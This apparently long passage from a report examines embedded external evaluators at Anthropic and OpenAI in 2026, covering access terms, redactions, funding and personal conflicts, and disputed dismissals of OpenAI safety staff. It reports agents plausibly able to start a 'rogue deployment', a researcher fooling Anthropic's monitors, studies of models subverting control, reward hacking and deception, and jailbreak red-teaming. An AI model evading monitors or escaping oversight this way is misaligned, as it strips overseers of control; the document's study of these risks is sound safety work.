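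In the same weeks, METR was doing broader work with four companies, but less closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

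METR organised its findings under means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether anything would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The conclusion does not mean that any agent had tried. It implies that the companies' safety depended partly on their monitoring, and METR's researcher had found faults in Anthropic's.

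Each company received a private report. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors agreed to the same exercise at the same time, which has not yet happened with any embedded assessment.

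The next visit followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August investigating what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues list serious limitations. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine infrastructure data, and they had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site still helped, because they could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate.

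METR and Redwood also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators who leave after three weeks have no way to check whether the faults they reported were fixed, which is a strong argument for a permanent presence.

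### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead whether or not other companies did.

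On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments. Later that month, companies also pledged in an agreement with the White House to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would test models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Faculty, the AI firm within Accenture that will lead the work, had previously advised Meta on biosecurity for Muse Spark. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report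 it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic said that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so evaluators are supposed to examine the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio as an evaluator and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

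Press accounts of the announcement, which concerned six METR employees, emphasised different terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could require METR to remove some sensitive findings. Both accounts are accurate, so METR can publish its conclusions but may have to leave out much of the evidence for them.

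OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners with different jobs.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. If they all work full-time, that is about two years of one person's labour, compared with three weeks for METR's pilot at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the means by which people align and control them or their successors. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The claims support one another. Finding no attempts during internal use is reassuring only if the company could have detected one, and good test results are less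 reassuring if training rewarded the model for looking good in tests.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the developer rewards a model for successful results. It will look especially for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

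Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It will examine how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. That restriction is severe because the risks of unreleased models are the main reason for working inside the company. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete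 assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but the company will also publish findings.

The table compares the terms of the two programmes. They differ between partners, especially at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
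| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research, plus teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Internal tools and unpublished data, including data on benchmarks, computing power and staff use of AI | Selected models, checkpoints, training records, evaluations and monitoring records, depending on the partner |
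| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews in METR's first long assessment | Apollo Research may talk to approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with others |
| Payment | None to METR, which received free use of models; Anthropic pays Accenture | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove unpublished information; METR may disclose that it did so and whether it mattered | OpenAI may ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove confidential information; both may explain the effect |
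| Escalation | Unclear | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, and to the board's safety committee directly |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, which makes OpenAI's terms better than Anthropic's in this respect. Anthropic can redact any unpublished information, and readers have to trust that it does so only for the reasons it gives.

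### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In the longest embedded assessment so far to produce a public report, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, and finished on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project. They interviewed Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and employees' use of AI.

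METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and said it would not be surprised if the true one were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

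The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

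METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". News reports left out much of this detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a broader claim than one about well-specified tasks.

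Readers cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

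Anthropic's reason is plausible, and there is a safety argument for it, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up everyone. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas if the redacted evidence were just a number, they would only have to trust METR to report it correctly. Other experts can't say whether they would have interpreted the evidence differently.

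The redactions most weaken the report's claims about the future. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of METR's central conclusions that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He concludes from the report that AI might largely take over its own improvement within a year. That inference depends heavily on the absence of bottlenecks, and Anthropic withheld details about bottlenecks, among other things.

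During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so outsiders still have no independent figure for the split, which is one of the best measures of how seriously a company takes safety.

In the Frontier Risk Report in the spring, METR reported few important redactions by any of the four companies, but in the autumn Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence. The change of subject probably explains the difference. A competitor learns little of value from an assessment of whether agents might go rogue, but could learn a lot from the details of how a leading company makes progress.

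### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

Safety researchers quickly objected that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews essential because employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

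Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test. Apollo can look for records of the test, but if it finds none and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, it can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of information that is hardest for outsiders to get elsewhere.

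According to NPR, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

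The evaluators have less access than employees do, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but there were no standards when Altman made his promise in September either. Mowshowitz's judgement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is sensible. He welcomes the programme, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its agreement with the White House and did not mention the stronger promise.

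The argument about access can distract from what evaluators produce with it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR's work at Anthropic supports her point. Few outsiders have seen so much of a developer's research, yet the resulting report is harder to check than a benchmark score for a model with public weights, which anyone with the hardware can reproduce. Access lets evaluators collect evidence, but the public gets that evidence only if the evaluators can publish it or another team can repeat the work.

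### GovAI's proposed design

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices: which systems evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what contract governs the work, what they publish, and whom they can alert if they find something serious. Many of the paper's recommendations go beyond current practice.

Evaluators should start by examining whether monitoring covers the important work of internal agents and reliably flags harmful behaviour, whether agents can get around the restrictions on them, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use. Later assessments could also cover the protection of model weights, or whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down.

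They propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This is a more useful standard than "employee-like", because an ordinary employee may see very little outside their own team. They also propose that the developer should grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce can ask for more access and the company decides whether to grant it, although Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

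The paper recommends continuous assessments, because a developer's models, tools and permissions change all the time, and a separate investigation after a serious incident. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to what the paper recommends. The paper's interim approach is periodic visits that last as long as the work requires. OpenAI's pilots resemble this, except that Apollo's and Transluce's have fixed lengths.

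Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and the developer would state publicly which recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Eventually, evaluators would take the most serious of these to the government if nobody else had dealt with them.

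The paper identifies drawbacks to embedding evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and those that send staff to sit inside one company may have to cut back on testing models before release. Developers also take on legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also order the disclosure of an embedded evaluator's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, companies that invite evaluators in take on a risk that competitors can avoid by keeping them out.

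The paper's suggestions for reassuring developers include exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. These would go too far, because companies with something to hide would be the most likely to use them, and readers could then take little comfort from the favourable reports that did appear. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that a company has withdrawn.

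### Whether embedded evaluators are still external

External evaluators who work inside a developer can look much like its employees. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's desks, equipment and internal tools. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce remain outsiders, though, when judged by who interprets and publishes the results, because each writes its own conclusions and can say when redactions have weakened the case for them. Goodfire is a borderline case. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it counts as specialist help that developers buy for their in-house evaluations unless Goodfire also publishes its own judgement of how OpenAI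 is doing.

Gyges objects more fundamentally that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei's comparison with banking is weak on this last point, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away when it dislikes their report, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic also showed in the autumn that it can remove a question from an assessment already under way.

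A developer can stop sending models to remote evaluators too, but an embedded evaluator has more to lose because it has spent months learning one company's systems and has organised its staff around working there. METR acknowledged in its November report that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it still published the criticism.

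## Payment, contracts and personal ties between evaluators and developers

An evaluator can be outside a company and still depend on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. A developer could gain such influence by paying the evaluator, controlling what it publishes or choosing who gets the job, or through personal and commercial ties. Even an honest evaluator who hopes to be invited back may drop an awkward question or soften the wording of a finding without readers knowing.

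### Money

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. According to OpenAI, the payment can be money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and never depends on the results. OpenAI does not say who declines, so readers cannot tell from this policy whether it paid the assessors named in its system cards, such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular.

An evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result still wants the developer's next contract. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers of mortgage securities and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. There is no documented case like this in frontier AI, but one would be hard to detect because outsiders can rarely repeat a test on the same model checkpoint.

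METR relies on donations and says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It accepts model access and free tokens, which it says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that the ones METR receives could be worth millions of dollars. He does not suspect METR of reselling them.

The tokens probably matter less as income than as something a company can take away. Adan and colleagues classify a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests, they found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its infrastructure had at most partial independence. METR is in a similar position, because a developer could not bankrupt it but could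 stop it from testing that developer's unreleased models.

Gyges also links the donations to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit AI work, and its largest donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, and later a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the RAND money for METR from the start, but admits he cannot prove it.

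The financial link between Anthropic and METR is indirect, and the donors' interests conflict. They would gain if Anthropic prospered, but they also fund AI safety groups because they fear what AI could do, so they would presumably want to hear bad news. The link is worth disclosing, but it is weak evidence that METR evaluates Anthropic leniently.

Evaluators that run businesses have more direct commercial interests. Apollo Research is developing software that monitors AI agents, and frontier developers are obvious potential customers because they run so many agents. If one of them bought the software, Apollo would be assessing the safety of a client. Irregular is a security company that tests models as part of its business.

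Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its two best-known partners, Accenture and METR, do not fully meet this standard. Anthropic pays Accenture, which is large enough to easily survive losing the contract. But Accenture's main business is helping other companies adopt technology, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading AI supplier. METR has no such business, but its staff inside Anthropic use the company's equipment, tools and tokens.

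### Control of publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. One excerpt lets a tester use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the tester's own work and anything the tester produced with a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

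The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots". Outsiders often test an early checkpoint that is never released to the public, so the launch of the finished model may not end the confidentiality of their results. A separate, less restrictive excerpt exempts results from the publicly available version when they appear in non-commercial research. It also ends most other confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets. By then, the results would be too old to influence a decision about any current model. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so some evaluators may have negotiated different terms.

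One of the excerpts makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause could not, without permission, tell its readers that OpenAI had the right to approve its report, so OpenAI helped readers by publishing this language.

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists some it has approved, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. But the excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, and the list does not show how many other reports it changed or blocked. The known changes are small. For example, METR had to remove a reference to an unpublished draft from its account of the gpt-oss review. For work inside the company, OpenAI's newer agreement with Apollo narrows the grounds for redaction by forbidding OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

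Anthropic has also loosened its control over METR's reviews. It could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review of its findings on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms. The METR review published two weeks later mentions a right to redact unpublished information, which METR could disclose, but no veto.

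METR has provided the best evidence that dependence on developers affects an evaluator's work. In its spring report on four companies' internal agents, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the exercise. It gave the example of a "silent exit option", which let a company drop out without public notice. If the companies with the worst findings are the most likely to leave, the remaining reports will make the industry look safer than it is. METR also let companies remove some supporting details without flagging each removal, because it judged those details unimportant to its conclusions.

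METR resisted one common form of control by telling the companies explicitly that it was not asking for their approval when it sent them a draft a week before publication. Its dependence on the companies is known to have affected only its procedure, and there is no sign that it changed a conclusion to please anyone.

Evaluators' secrecy rules can also make their work harder to check. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality at METR, covering model access, funding and relationships with developers. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer from leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge the team's judgement.

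### Choosing the evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator can pick a lenient one, or one whose methods are unlikely to find the problem it is worried about, so it may not need to pressure anyone. Evaluators know this, and Adan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

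Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that developers drop evaluators who criticise them. METR criticised the company's reasoning about automated research in the spring, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in the autumn. METR then said that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. But a company that already welcomes scrutiny is the most likely to keep a critic, so this case is weak evidence about other developers.

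Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, weeks after the institute had reported serious misconduct by Mythos 5. The White House's request that month to withhold new models from the institute is a likelier explanation than retaliation, despite the timing, and the institute did test Mythos 5.2.

If developers did not choose their evaluators, someone else would have to. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House favours having the industry police itself, although some officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have an incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them, and few companies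 would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

### Personal ties

People who evaluate frontier models often know the people who build them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

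A friendship with someone at the developer may influence an evaluator's judgement on questions with no clear right answer, such as whether to believe an engineer's explanation or ask again for a missing document, though it is unlikely to make the evaluator falsify a score. Evaluators who hope to work at a developer one day have a similar reason to be lenient. Personal ties can also help an evaluation, because former employees know where to look for problems and friends may speak more frankly than strangers.

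Gyges argues in his essay that METR was never independent enough to be a check on Anthropic. He says the rules for accountants would probably require it to recuse itself, and he suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. That would be sensible, because METR has a policy of reducing conflicts and disclosing those that remain, and an outside review would show whether it follows the policy. Gyges goes too far when he calls Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, since a poor comparison does not prove bad faith.

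METR does not seem to have replied to the essay directly. In an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had already conceded part of his point. It said that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use.

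Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raised a related doubt nine days after the essay appeared, writing in a personal capacity and not in reply to Gyges. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models would try to escape human control. Even when an accountant has a conflict of interest, others can check the accounts against established standards, but an evaluator of misalignment has to rely much more on judgement, which gives personal ties more room to influence the result.

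METR's critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. According to Curi, some attack evaluators for their links with effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Such links would tend to make an evaluator overstate danger, while ties to companies would tend to make it understate danger. An evaluator could have both biases, but they would not neatly cancel out. In its published work, METR has disagreed with Anthropic on specific points while agreeing that the immediate risk was low, which fits neither suspicion well.

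### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

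OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It has not said publicly which information they mishandled or who received it, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, says the company told him verbally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR.

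Of the other two, Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

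In that letter, published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to the press any concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

An outsider cannot tell who is right without the evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and the three may have broken rules that OpenAI enforces for good reason. Either way, an employee who hears that METR's main contact lost his job over his contact with METR, and does not know what he did wrong, has good reason to say less to the next evaluator.

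The researchers' fears have since come true only partly. OpenAI kept METR and named it an embedded partner in November. But it also restricted which employees Apollo Research could talk to freely and what Apollo could publish from those conversations. It may have planned these limits before the dismissals.

### Bias among a developer's own staff

Employees who evaluate their own company's models have a bigger conflict of interest than most outsiders. Many hold equity, so a delayed launch can cost them money, and their managers may be waiting for the launch. Employees who annoy the company can also lose their salaries, while an outside evaluator who does so can lose access to its models.

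There is some evidence that this affects results. The main mistakes METR found in Anthropic's reports, such as counting a missing survey answer as a "no", made the company's position look safer. One would expect this if employees unconsciously favoured reassuring conclusions. But METR was looking for claims that were too reassuring, so it was less likely to notice mistakes in the other direction.

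Equity also gives employees a reason to find problems, because a disaster after launch could cost shareholders far more than a delay. OpenAI's staff reported the alignment failures that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Employees can also see much more than outsiders, because they can inspect the training process, compare dozens of checkpoints and run experiments on a scale that few outsiders can afford.

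A less biased evaluator can still produce a worse estimate. An outsider with three days and no training records may miss a danger that an employee with a conflict of interest would find in an afternoon. The outsider is more useful when the evidence is already available and the question is how to interpret it, because an employee's interests do the most damage there.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

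The AI Evaluator Forum, which develops standards for outside evaluation, has tried to define an acceptable relationship between evaluators and developers. In September 2026 it published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity, so some signatories would benefit from the terms.

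The table compares the conditions with two current arrangements.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and full editorial control, with no other significant business between the two | Mostly met. METR takes no cash but accepts free tokens and has social ties to staff | Transluce takes no payment. Apollo plans to sell monitoring software |
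| Several expert evaluators, free to say where they disagree | Partly met. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture | Mostly met. OpenAI has four partners with different specialities |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms, with narrow redactions and direct contact with the board | Partly met. Anthropic can redact any unpublished information | Partly met. Transluce can reach the board's safety committee but cannot publish results on internal models |
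| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met. Donations protect METR's income, but Anthropic can end its access | Unclear. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Closest to being met | Not met |

Accenture's work for Anthropic fits the first condition less well. The signatories allow evaluators to accept payment that does not depend on their findings, but they rule out other significant business with the developer. A consulting firm that also helps its clients use the developer's products would struggle to meet that requirement.

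The third condition would stop a company from hiding an embarrassing fact, but it might not have given readers much more of the evidence redacted from METR's November assessment. The signatories would let a company redact material to protect critical interests in intellectual property, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that its redactions to the assessment protected such an interest.

The Forum also has a standard for outside evaluations of any kind, AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least to be able to send a model open-ended queries, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time for thorough testing, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. The Forum lists METR's spring report, SecureBio's published principles and a mental-health evaluation by Transluce as early examples of adoption.

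Ordinary pre-release testing often falls short of AEF-1. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was hardly enough for thorough work. OpenAI's 2025 contract language requires written approval of publications, which limits an evaluator's control over how it presents its results. An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 by itself, but it can meet the standard only if the developer agrees to the necessary terms.

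The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, would require the biggest change. The signatories want evaluators to be confident of their funding even after an unflattering report, which is difficult while the company being assessed pays them. Developers could pay into a common fund that someone else manages, and Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better than paying Accenture directly. However, a fund would not protect an evaluator's access, because a developer could still stop cooperating on tests of unreleased models.

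## Where evaluation expertise is held and how it moves

Secure funding and the freedom to publish are of little use to an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to find a problem. Evaluating a frontier model takes four kinds of expertise: knowledge of the subject being tested, such as virology or hacking; skill in eliciting what the model can do; knowledge of how its developer trained it; and judgement about what a result means for risk. Developers, governments and third-party evaluators hold these in very different proportions, and some are much easier to buy than others.

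### Who knows what

Most subject knowledge lies outside AI companies, because people acquire it by culturing viruses, breaking into networks or working for intelligence agencies. UK AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A developer can hire specialists or buy questions from them in almost any field except nuclear weapon design, where the government decides who may know the answers. Hacking expertise is also shifting toward developers because of their own models. OpenAI rates its newest models Critical for cybersecurity, and outside specialists may struggle to match their skill.

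Developers and outsiders are both skilled at elicitation. A developer's staff use their model every day, can train it further and can make many more attempts. But outsiders are very good at getting past refusals. The New York Times describes UK AISI's red team using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for producing anthrax. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

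Finding the most that a model can do on a long task is harder. Evaluators have to experiment with harnesses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISI, points out that they also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check how it reached its answers. None of this requires trade secrets, but it takes time and computing power, and outsiders usually have less of both.

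Only the developer knows in detail how it trained a model. Accounts differ on how much of this UK AISI learns. The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained, while the AI Security Institute's *About* page claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies describe their general methods and withhold the details. The institute's study of Mythos 5 fits the newspaper's account better, since the researchers wrote that they knew too little about the training to explain why later models behaved well. METR had a similar difficulty in its spring report on four companies' internal agents. It argued that monitors could rely on the agents' written reasoning partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

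No one kind of organisation is clearly best placed to judge risk. Developers have the most facts but also the strongest interest in a reassuring answer, and governments know more about who might misuse a model. METR specialises in this kind of judgement, and its three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring shows what it involves. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Reporting only the success rate of these attacks would have badly overstated the risk, because the researcher planned them in private notes, whereas a model would have had to plan them in reasoning that Anthropic could watch. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the notes, and that current models would therefore find the monitors very hard to beat.

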